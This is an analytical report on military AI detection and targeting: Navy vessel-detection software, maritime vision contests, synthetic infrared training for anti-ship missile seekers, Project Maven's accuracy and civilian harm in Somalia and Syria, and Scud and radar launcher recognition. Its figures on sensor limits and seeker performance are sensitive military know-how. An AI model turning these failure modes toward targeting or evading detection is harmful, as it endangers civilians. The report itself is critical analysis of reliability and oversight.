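IPS uses video from the ship's cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels in real time. According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), the bridge display will mark vessels on the video, combine them with information from the ship's other navigation sensors, and raise an alert when a vessel's course looks dangerous. The combat information center, the compartment from which the crew fights the ship, will receive the classification and predicted movements of each detected vessel. IPS also keeps machine-readable records of these contacts, so analysts can study normal traffic without copying paper logs.

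The same error can matter more in the combat information center than on the bridge. On the bridge, a false alert sends an officer to look through binoculars, and it hardly matters for avoiding a collision whether the approaching boat is a trawler or a patrol boat. In the combat information center, the crew may be deciding whether that boat is a threat, and a wrong classification could affect their decision. The published descriptions don't suggest that IPS itself judges whether a vessel is hostile.

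Neither Naval Today nor The Vanguard USA gives an error rate for IPS or describes an acceptance test. The Navy may have both and keep them private, but outsiders cannot tell how well the system works.

Even a low error rate could be a nuisance, because one camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the software reported a nonexistent vessel in 1 frame out of 10,000, it would do so about 11 times an hour. Tracking removes many such errors, because the software can wait until a detection has lasted for several frames. If errors in separate frames were independent, requiring three detections in a row would all but eliminate them. But a rock or a smear of salt on the lens stays in view from one frame to the next, so it can cause the same error repeatedly. For a crew, the error rate per frame would be less informative than the number of false alerts per hour in a given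 sea state and the share of real boats that the software found in time to avoid them.

### Thousands of hours of video

IPS follows a prototype called the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which records continuously from a ship's sensors and turns the recordings into training data. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) covers the delivery of the first kit in March but gives no error rate either. Applied Intuition says the prototype collected thousands of hours of data.

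Accounts differ on whether DECK also ran AI at sea. The Vanguard USA reports that DECK did not run "production AI", while Applied Intuition's March release describes real-time detection and classification, with overlays for operators. Both could be true if the software ran only as a trial. In that case, the company or the Navy could have compared the software's output with the recordings and calculated an error rate.

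Jason Brown, who manages the company's defence business, told DefenseScoop that driverless cars are a "solved problem" because their makers constantly collect data and retrain the software. Data from thousands of hours of ordinary sailing should include plenty of merchant ships, fishing boats and bad weather, which is useful for reducing false alarms. It probably includes very few attacking boats, so it is likely to be less useful for recognising an attack.

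Ships will send useful clips ashore when bandwidth and security allow, and engineers will use them to train new models. If the software picks the clips in which it detected something, the engineers will never see the boats it missed. Engineers will then send the new models to the ships over the air, which is quicker than waiting for a port visit. But each update is in effect a new detector, so test results for the old one may no longer apply.

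### Why cameras fail at sea level

A camera on a ship looks out almost horizontally, so distant vessels crowd into a thin strip near the horizon. From 20 metres above the water, the horizon is about 16 kilometres away. From 2 metres, a more likely height on a small uncrewed boat, it is about 5 kilometres away. A vessel's width in the image is roughly

width in pixels = (length / distance) × (pixels across the image / field of view in radians)

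If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, a 150-metre destroyer seen from the side at 5 kilometres is about 55 pixels wide. A 10-metre boat at the same distance is less than 4 pixels wide, which gives a network little detail to classify it by.

The camera also pitches and rolls with the ship. Software with only one camera can estimate a boat's distance from how far below the horizontal its waterline appears. For a boat 5 kilometres away and a camera 20 metres up, that angle is only about 0.23 degrees, treating the sea as flat. If the software misjudges the camera's tilt by up to 0.1 degrees, its estimate could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.9 kilometres. A destroyer can measure the distance with radar, but a small boat may not have radar. Fixed cameras on shore avoid the problem. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (Carrillo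 Perez, 2024) reports that, with such cameras, the average error in a ship's position was 18 metres at ranges up to 400 metres and 44 metres at ranges from 400 to 1,200 metres.

Swell can hide a low boat behind a crest for several seconds, and the software may lose track of it. Sun glint produces bright, flickering patches that can cover a boat or look like one. Haze makes a grey hull fade into a grey sky. Spray is worse because it blocks the lens. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, Project Maven, told The Wire China that some of the military's algorithms run on video from vessels with a single camera, where even a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking. A second lens some distance away would help because the same drop can't cover both, although heavy spray could still wet both.

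Infrared cameras see through haze and smoke better than ordinary cameras do. However, Westlake (2021) explains in *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* that fog scatters the radiation heavily because its droplets measure 5 to 15 micrometres, about the same as the wavelengths these cameras record. Rain can remove as much as 20% of the signal per kilometre, which would leave about a third of it after 5 kilometres. It also coats the ship and its surroundings in a thin layer of water, which reduces the thermal contrast between them.

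Westlake describes an older detection method, the contrast box filter, that shows why this contrast matters. It compares a box around a possible ship with a ring of background:

C = ((μ_T − μ_B)² + σ_T²) / σ_B

μ_T and μ_B are the average brightness of the target box and the background, and σ_T and σ_B are their standard deviations. A high C suggests a ship. Suppose a warm hull is 5 units brighter than the sea, with σ_T at 2 and σ_B at 1. C is then 29. If rain cuts the difference to 2 units and σ_T to 1, C falls to 5. If the weather stays dry but a rougher sea raises σ_B to 3, C falls to about 10. The ship is the same size in all three cases. Neural networks don't use this formula, but they have to work with the same weakened contrast.

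### Scores from the MaCVi contests

The best recent public measurements come from the Maritime Computer Vision workshop (MaCVi), which runs contests aimed largely at uncrewed boats. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of five contests that closed in March 2026.

| Task | Test data | Best ranked entry | Comparison | Main failure |
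|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find vessels and navigation marks in thermal images | 381 images from German, British and Dutch waters | average precision 0.49 | 0.31 for a basic detector | small objects |
| Find buoys and match them to a chart | 924 photographs | F1 0.79 | 0.30 for a basic model | missed 31% of buoys |
| Outline and name everything in view | 1,203 images taken from small boats | quality score 53.5 out of 100 | 57.3 for a specialised model outside the contest | small objects in crowded scenes |
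| Find obstacles using a small onboard computer | images of the same kind, at 30 or more frames a second | F1 0.66 | 0.67 for the previous year's winner | 37% of reports were false |
| Label scenes using a camera, thermal images and laser ranging | a daytime set and a hidden night set | overlap on moving obstacles 79% by day, 35% by night | 70% and 37% for the organisers' model | darkness |

Average precision combines precision and recall across all thresholds into one number. The thermal score of 0.49 looks poor partly because the organisers averaged over several standards for box placement, the strictest of which required a 95% overlap with the true box. At the usual standard of 50% overlap, the winner scored 0.83. The median navigation mark was about 8 pixels wide and 19 high, so a box of the right size but three pixels too far to one side would overlap the true box by 47% and count as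 wrong. The same error on a ship 200 pixels wide would leave an overlap of 97%.

The winning entry for thermal images took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. A ship at 20 knots travels a nautical mile in three minutes. The third-placed team scored 0.47 while processing about 1.5 images a second, so a much faster system achieved most of the winner's accuracy, though it was still far too slow to keep up with video. The winning team also trained on the test images, using its own detectors' guesses as labels. The gain seems to have been small, but a crew entering new waters could not train on that day's images in advance.

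Uncrewed boats have little space or power for computing, so the contest on a small onboard computer is probably the closest to their situation. The winning model found 70% of the moving obstacles, and 63% of its reports were correct. By the formula used for xView3, that is about one mistake per correct report. Its labels for water, sky and obstacles had an average overlap of 94% with the correct ones, but most of a sea view is water and sky. The scoring for these images was also lenient in that it did not count false reports of boats against a pier or the shore, where much of the clutter is, as extra false positives.

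At night, the overlap between predicted and actual moving obstacles fell by more than half for the winner and from 70% to 7% for the runner-up, even though all the teams had thermal images and laser ranging. The drop may be exaggerated because the daytime images came with labels, which let teams tune their models to them, but the score of the organisers' own model fell almost as far. Extra sensors evidently don't help much unless the network has learned when to stop relying on the camera.

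IPS could be much better than any of these. A destroyer has room for larger computers and better cameras, and thousands of hours of video is far more than the 704 training images in the thermal contest. The contests show which figures to ask for, particularly results at night and for small boats, which a single average would hide.

### A frigate missing from the training images

A navy may have few infrared images of an opponent's ships, and one solution is to make synthetic ones. In research funded by the missile maker MBDA, Westlake built computer models of ships from ten classes and generated 972,000 infrared images of them. The aim was to develop a detector for anti-ship missiles, which select their targets in the last moments of flight without a human operator.

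The test used 940 frames of real infrared video showing a Belgian Karel Doorman-class frigate leaving the naval base at Devonport in south-west England. The video also showed buildings, a rocky shore, a buoy and reflections on the water.

| Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ships without added sea, sky or clutter | 100% | 11% | 0.20 |
| Synthetic ships with varied sea, sky and clutter | 100% | 69% | 0.82 |
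| The same, plus 8,343 real photographs | 99% | 91% | 0.95 |

The first detector missed the frigate in almost nine out of ten frames but never reported a ship where there was none, so its precision alone would have made it look perfect. Training with varied backgrounds raised recall sharply, and adding real photographs raised it further. The photographs were ordinary Google Images pictures converted to greyscale, and they improved the best score only after Westlake adjusted their brightness and contrast to match the infrared video.

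The scores in the table are optimistic because Westlake used the test video to pick the best result from each training run and to set the brightness of the photographs. The 940 frames are also much less evidence than they seem, because they show one ship on one passage and each frame closely resembles the one before. A fairer test would use other ships on other days, with no adjustment afterwards.

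More training also made the second detector worse. Its F1 fell from 0.82 after 12 rounds to 0.67 after 20, as it learned details peculiar to synthetic images. An over-the-air update could make a ship's detector worse in the same way if engineers tested the updated detector only on images like its training images.

The software found the frigate more easily than it identified its class. The Karel Doorman class was not among the ten in training, and the software always chose the highest-scoring of those ten. In 62% of its detections, the second detector labelled the ship as Akizuki class, a Japanese destroyer, and in 30% as Jiangkai II class, a Chinese frigate. It never labelled the ship as a ferry, so it had learned something about what warships look like. But an officer relying on the label would have mistaken a Belgian ship for a Chinese one in nearly a third of the detections. Westlake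 puts the number of military ship classes in service at about 2,300, so a detector trained on only ten needs an "unknown" option.

The only labelled ship in the video was a warship, so the video could not show how often the software would misidentify a harmless vessel as a warship. Training on real images does not guarantee accuracy either. Manson says that accuracy on Chinese vessels is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous collection of images.

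### Adapting, and knowing when it has failed

Naval officials talk in public mostly about adaptation. As Secretary of the Navy, John Phelan said in February 2026 that DECK turns ships into "learning systems, not static platforms". In a white paper by the software company Latent AI (2026), Alex Campbell, the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit, says that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, and that the software has to adapt to each ocean and to an adversary's changing tactics. Campbell's example is about the seabed, but the light, coasts and boats that a surface camera records also differ from place to place.

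Officials also want crews to be comfortable with the software. Defense One (2025) reports that the company Rebellion was asking sailors for advice on Iris, its target-processing software, before ship tests planned for 2026. According to a statement in Seapower, another company, Striveworks, moved models quickly between vessels, sensors and sea states, which "bolsters the AI-assisted Commander's confidence". Striveworks says it usually aims to deliver an updated and fully tested model within 24 hours. That is fast for retraining, but a ship under attack has minutes, so its crew would have to use the model already aboard.

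Confidence in the system is useful only if it drops when the system stops working. None of these statements calls for a warning of failure, though a crew needs one. A display with no vessels on it looks the same whether the sea is empty or salt has covered the lens. The detector's confidence scores can't warn the crew of this failure, because a boat that the software misses has no score on the display.

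The Naval Postgraduate School's *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests running several models on suspect data and comparing their conclusions. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a wet lens spoils the image for every model. A destroyer could also check the camera against its other sensors. Radar and AIS show many ships that should be visible to the camera, so the software could track the share of these it detects and warn the crew when that share drops. This would catch a dirty lens or thick fog, but it would help less with small wooden boats, which may appear on neither radar nor AIS.

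Testers can also look for the software's limits before it goes to sea. Kitware describes a toolkit, built for a Pentagon testing programme, that applies increasingly strong simulated disturbances to images and records where a model stops being reliable. Testers can use it without seeing inside the model or its training data, and without paying for new footage. The results could give a crew a written limit, such as the fog density beyond which they should not trust an empty display. But simulated fog and spray may differ from real fog and spray, as Westlake's first synthetic ships differed from real ships, so the Navy would still need to check some of those limits at sea.

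## Project Maven, from Somalia to the Red Sea and the Pacific

Manson's example of sea spray on a lens comes from a late stage of Project Maven, which began over land. The Pentagon started the programme in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out people and vehicles. The software now searches satellite images too, and US forces have used it to look for both missile launchers and ships. The test results are secret, and most of what outsiders know about the software's accuracy comes from a few officials and from Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*.

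### From a yellow box to a strike

CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven is the programme and the Maven Smart System is the software in which officers see its results. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon supply the neural networks used as vision models. The data company Palantir builds the Smart System, which puts the models' detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals and other information. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it.

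When a model finds a possible target in a satellite image or drone video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) followed the army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the system through a series of exercises, and describes the steps that follow confirmation. Staff select the confirmed objects they may lawfully attack, rank them, and assign each to a unit that can fire. The request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts assess the damage in the same system.

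OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an extract from a Bloomberg feature, describes one of the corps' early trials, held in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, which fired.

People have a smaller role in this process than they used to. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson counted six points at which people had been involved in the corps' decisions. With the Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike in 2023 and 2024, when Manson did this reporting.

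The analyst's check can remove false positives, but it can't find the launchers that the model missed, because the model draws no box around them. To find them, someone would have to search the image without the software's help, which is the work Maven was meant to save.

### Launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, disclosed that Maven's models had helped find targets that US forces then attacked. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest known confirmation of such use. The models helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. They also helped identify rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement, were attacking merchant ships. Central Command said it had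 destroyed several of these launchers and vessels that month.

Central Command had tried out the models in exercises for about a year and began using them in operations after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Moore said the models helped find possible targets but did not verify or fire at them. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she told Bloomberg.

The strikes suggest that some detections were useful, but they don't provide an error rate. Moore did not say how many detections people had rejected or how many launchers the models had missed. A destroyed launcher is at most evidence of one correct detection, because other intelligence may have found it first.

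Moore also said that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is plausible for a rock labelled as a boat, but much less so for a fishing skiff labelled as a threat. Moore did compare a different kind of software with people, saying that in exercises late in 2023 a program that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon "frequently fell short" of human performance.

### Accuracy from one country to the next

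Maven's first field test was in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. The team had a contact there, and Manson told Hendrix that the team also chose Somalia because a failure would upset fewer people. The models judged each video frame separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off. They also marked almost everything in view. The operators soon disconnected the software.

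A contractor then worked beside the operators to make it usable. They considered, for example, whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom nobody watching the video had noticed. Even so, the detections were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

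New terrain alone can't explain that result, because the team had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. In the Philippines, new terrain was the main problem, as people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that models that had succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines. Manson put the figure at 30% or lower in her interview with The Wire China.

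After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff could not use them to judge whether a strike had succeeded. The team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the models. Scores began to rise again, though Manson does not say by how much.

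By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine. Retraining had therefore made the models useful within about three months, but Russia's attempt to take Kyiv was over by then. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and pictures of damaged Russian tanks in snow would have been hard to collect before the war. Labelling was also a problem, because Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent and who sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of the work on vision models, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

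| Place and time | Reported figure | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from December 2017 | wrong more than half the time | precision, below 50% |
| Afghanistan, date not given | 70% | unclear |
| Philippines, date not given | 30% or lower | unclear |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | unclear |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | about 60% for tanks, against 84% for soldiers | recall |

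None of these figures comes with a description of the test images, a threshold or a false-positive rate. The Ukrainian figure of 10% may have been recall, which would mean the models missed nine targets in ten. It may instead have been precision, in which case nine boxes in ten were wrong but the models might still have found most of the tanks. An officer with enough time could check every box and discard the wrong ones, but this would not recover the missed targets.

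The figures can't show a trend over time either, because the models, the objects and perhaps the measures changed between places. The comparison between Afghanistan and the Philippines is the most useful because, according to the review, it involves the same models in two settings. It suggests that results from one country are a poor predictor of results in another, and that a navy should be wary of accuracy figures from any sea other than the one where it will operate.

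### Sixty per cent against 84

*NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats the best-known figures on Maven's accuracy, which come from Bloomberg's 2024 feature. Using various types of image, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and fell to 30% in snow.

"Correctly identified a tank" most naturally means the share of real tanks that the soldiers and the software each recognised, which is recall. This report calls the task classification, because it didn't include determining whose tank it was. The published comparison doesn't establish whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images, or how long the soldiers had. It also omits how often each called something else a tank, which matters because a soldier who called every vehicle a tank would score 100%.

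Having even a figure for soldiers is some progress. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to say whether its models were better or worse than people, partly because it had no measure of how well people did.

Two years later, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), an article about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also gave Maven's accuracy as roughly 60%, but for "objects" in general, and attributed the figure to the Defense Department's own data. No newer overall figure appears to be public. The models in use today are probably better than those of 2024, as commercial vision models are, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether they are still less accurate in snow than in clear weather.

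In Probasco's one example of how the corps dealt with such gaps, soldiers noticed that a model was doing worse as the weather changed, and developers then improved it across different conditions. The exercises ran on a 90-day cycle of development and testing, so problems like this came up regularly. The method depends on soldiers noticing such problems, which is easier in an exercise because the organisers know where the targets are.

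### Chinese destroyers

In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. It did this partly to put the models on cheap attack drones that could help defend Taiwan, because an opponent could jam a drone that needs a human pilot. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a demonstration in the summer of 2025 for General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which showed that the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

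A successful demonstration shows that the models can recognise a destroyer under some conditions, but not how often they would miss one or mistake another ship for one. Such misidentification can be common: Westlake's detector labelled a Belgian frigate as Chinese in 30% of its detections. Manson judges that accuracy remains below what anyone would want, but gives no number.

Some of the shortfall arose because the models arrived late and were difficult to fit to drones from many manufacturers. The manufacturers often preferred their own software, although Manson understands that they had trained it on far less data. A good score for a Maven model would therefore be no evidence that a drone running other software performs well.

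People in the military have told Manson that they could accept more errors at sea than on land, because a missed shot at sea would hit water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city. In a war over Taiwan, commanders might treat a section of the sea as enemy waters after giving merchant ships and small civilian boats time to leave. A model that could detect ships there without identifying them would then be good enough, provided that US vessels stayed out of the area.

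Base rates support this argument if the area really is almost empty of civilians. Suppose it contains 50 hostile ships and 5 others. A system that treats every ship as hostile is right 91% of the time. If 450 fishing boats have also stayed, it is right 10% of the time. It would be hard to confirm that the boats had left, because many don't broadcast on AIS. The comparison with a city also considers only missiles that miss their targets, which may land in water. It leaves out missiles that hit the wrong ship because a drone aimed them at it.

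### What users gain

The strongest argument for Maven is the amount of imagery it can search. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. For most images, the alternative to software that finds 60% of the tanks is therefore no review at all.

Software that is less accurate than soldiers can still find far more tanks if it searches every image. In an invented example, 1,000 tanks are spread evenly across a set of images, and the staff has time to examine 5% of the images. Soldiers who recognise 84% of the tanks they see will find 42, while software that recognises 60% and searches every image will find 600.

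The software will also report things that aren't tanks. If its precision is 40%, in line with the reports from Somalia, the 600 tanks come with 900 false positives. If soldiers then check every detection and classify 84% of the tanks and 84% of the other objects correctly, they will approve 504 tanks and 144 other objects, so 22% of the approved targets will be wrong. That is accurate enough for deciding where to send a drone for a closer look, but not nearly accurate enough to justify a strike without further evidence.

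Maven also saves staff. Probasco reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and which many officers regard as the most efficient in US military history. Supporters expect Maven to save civilian lives too. After a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if AI had been analyzing the drone's video. Kraus thinks software could plausibly spot civilians whom people overlook, but considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

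Speed is the benefit users most often quantify. One targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. According to Kraus, an officer described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

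The officer's estimate of 80 targets an hour doesn't show how many were correct. If 5% of approvals were wrong at either speed, the number of wrong approvals would rise from 1.5 an hour to 4. The extra speed could be harmless if Maven only removed clerical work, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, has said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data. But if the officer also spent less time looking at each image, the error rate could rise along with the number of targets. Recording how often an officer rejects a proposed target, and then slipping known false targets into the queue, would help show whether the extra speed came from less clerical work or less careful checking.

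The number of targets has grown since. On its busiest day of supporting Ukraine, the corps passed on 267 targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to help sort and summarise information, and about 5,000 afterwards. Manson warns that people are becoming less able to cross-check targets as the pace increases. This is partly due to staffing choices. Eight officers working eight-hour shifts could give each of 5,000 targets about 45 seconds. Giving each target ten minutes would take more than 100 officers on the same shifts, still far fewer than the Iraq cell employed.

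### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept in November, is the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a particular place. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

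| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small, with about 9 such strikes before and 31 or more after. A difference of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in four.

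Other changes could explain both increases. In the spring of 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* (2019) adds that a target had also had to pose a threat to the United States, but after the change membership of the armed group Al-Shabaab was enough. Officers lower in the chain of command could then approve strikes too. The new designation covered about the last eight months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two policies.

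Maven failed early in Somalia, and operators disconnected it soon after it arrived. This weakens the case against it, because the software can't have influenced many strikes for some unknown part of the "after" period. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The data support the study's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but one could hardly have detected a modest reduction from them.

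The counts are uncertain because the records rely heavily on local reports, and it can be hard to establish which country carried out a strike. Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2019 and reviewed them for nine months. The study's minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely US actions. The study therefore seems to include weaker allegations, which would matter most if they were more common in one period than in the other.

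The military's figures for civilian deaths are too low to be very useful. In February 2020 Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, acknowledged two civilian deaths since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars estimated 71 to 139 at the time. By June 2026 the official count had reached six, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamame?").

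Palantir responded to the study by saying that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its quoted reply contains no data. The published article includes no response from the Pentagon. Analysts could make a much better comparison if they had a list of the strikes that began with a Maven detection and could compare them with other strikes made in the same months under the same rules.

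Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is better documented. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm labourer who was in the vehicle with two friends, told the US broadcaster NPR that they were going home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

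Maven correctly detected a vehicle, just as it had detected the person in the bushes in Somalia. If Barakat's account is true, the error was in identification. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation and has never released the results.

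## The search for mobile missile launchers, 1991 to 2026

The hunt for missile launchers also puts civilian vehicles at risk, because a mobile launcher is essentially a heavy lorry that carries a missile. Launchers are harder to pick out than ships at sea, which have few objects of their size nearby. A launcher may be one of thousands of large vehicles in a region, and its crew can hide it under trees or in a tunnel. During the 1991 Gulf War, commandos reported finding nine launchers under a single bridge on the Baghdad–Amman highway, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

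A launcher is easiest to locate when it fires. In 1991, US satellites detected Iraqi launches by the heat of the rocket motors, as the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* explains. But the crew could be five miles away within ten minutes, leaving aircraft up to 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. After another ten minutes at the same speed, the search area would grow to 314 square miles, although roads and terrain would rule out some of it.

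Delay also makes each report less likely to be correct. Suppose a detector finds 90% of launchers and wrongly reports 2% of lorries as launchers. In a region with 20 launchers and 20,000 lorries, it reports 18 launchers and 400 lorries, so about 4% of its reports are correct. If a launch narrows the search to an area with one launcher and 100 lorries, that share rises to about 31%. Ten minutes later, the search area may have grown to include 400 lorries, and the share falls to about 10%.

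### The Scud hunt in Iraq

Iraq fired 86 Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in early 1991. Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more.

Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen reviewed these claims in the summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), which PBS Frontline's *weapons* page quotes at length. They could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Most of the attacks had destroyed something, but most and possibly all of the objects destroyed were decoys, tanker lorries or other things that resembled launchers. If 5 of the 100 claims were right, their precision was 5%.

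Keaney and Cohen wrote that the tanker lorries' infrared and radar signatures were impossible to distinguish from those of launchers and support vehicles. A crew that mistook a lorry for a launcher in an infrared image could therefore have checked it against radar and become more confident in the mistake.

Even when strike crews already in the air saw a Scud launch, they could find the target well enough to attack it on only 8 of 42 occasions. More than 80% of launches took place at night, and the sensors on the F-15E and F-16L could rarely pick out a vehicle before it reached cover. Today's detection software, which these aircraft lacked, could not have recognised a launcher that the sensors failed to show.

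In public, commanders claimed to have destroyed only 16 mobile launchers and 30 fixed ones. Iraq said it had lost none to the strikes, and Time reported that the Pentagon later conceded the damage was less than it had thought. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. Some may have been destroyed without leaving any, but the wartime claims were far too high.

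The hunt may still have been useful. According to the Pentagon, launches fell from five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards. Crews who fear an attack may spend more time hiding and less time firing. Fewer launches protect the cities under fire, but this change in behaviour makes the launch rate a poor measure of how many launchers are left.

### Ten vehicles in a grass field

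Much of the research on recognising vehicles in radar images relies on MSTAR, a dataset that two US military research agencies released in the 1990s. Its usual test covers ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a bulldozer and a lorry, but no missile launcher. Each image shows one vehicle in the centre. Researchers train networks on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test them on images taken at 15 degrees.

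Recent networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of radar test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving a frame of background 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these images still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Most of the public MSTAR images come from the same grassy site, but the radar echo from grass varies. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes this to the height, density and water content of the plants. If one type of tank always stood on wetter grass, a network could learn to recognize the tank by the wet grass. Nobody outside the project can check whether this happened, because details of how the images were collected are not public.

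Shaya's network scored 98.5% when it saw only the vehicle, so MSTAR images contain enough information about the vehicles themselves to recognise them. But nobody can tell from the ordinary score whether a network has used that information. Researchers had noticed the problem by 2004, and the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists it among MSTAR's major flaws. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR.

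### New ground and new angles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a harder replacement. They flew a radar drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, including 15 kinds of truck, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. They tested ten recognition methods, and the table gives the best score in each test. Random guessing would score about 2.5%.

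| Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all scenes and angles | the same mix | 96.4% |
| one radar band | another band | 89.2% |
| depression angle of 15° | 30° | 63.2% |
| depression angle of 15° | 45° | 45.1% |
| depression angle of 15° | 60° | 21.3% |
| vehicles facing within one 60° arc | all other directions | 29.0% |
| sandstone and bare soil | city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |

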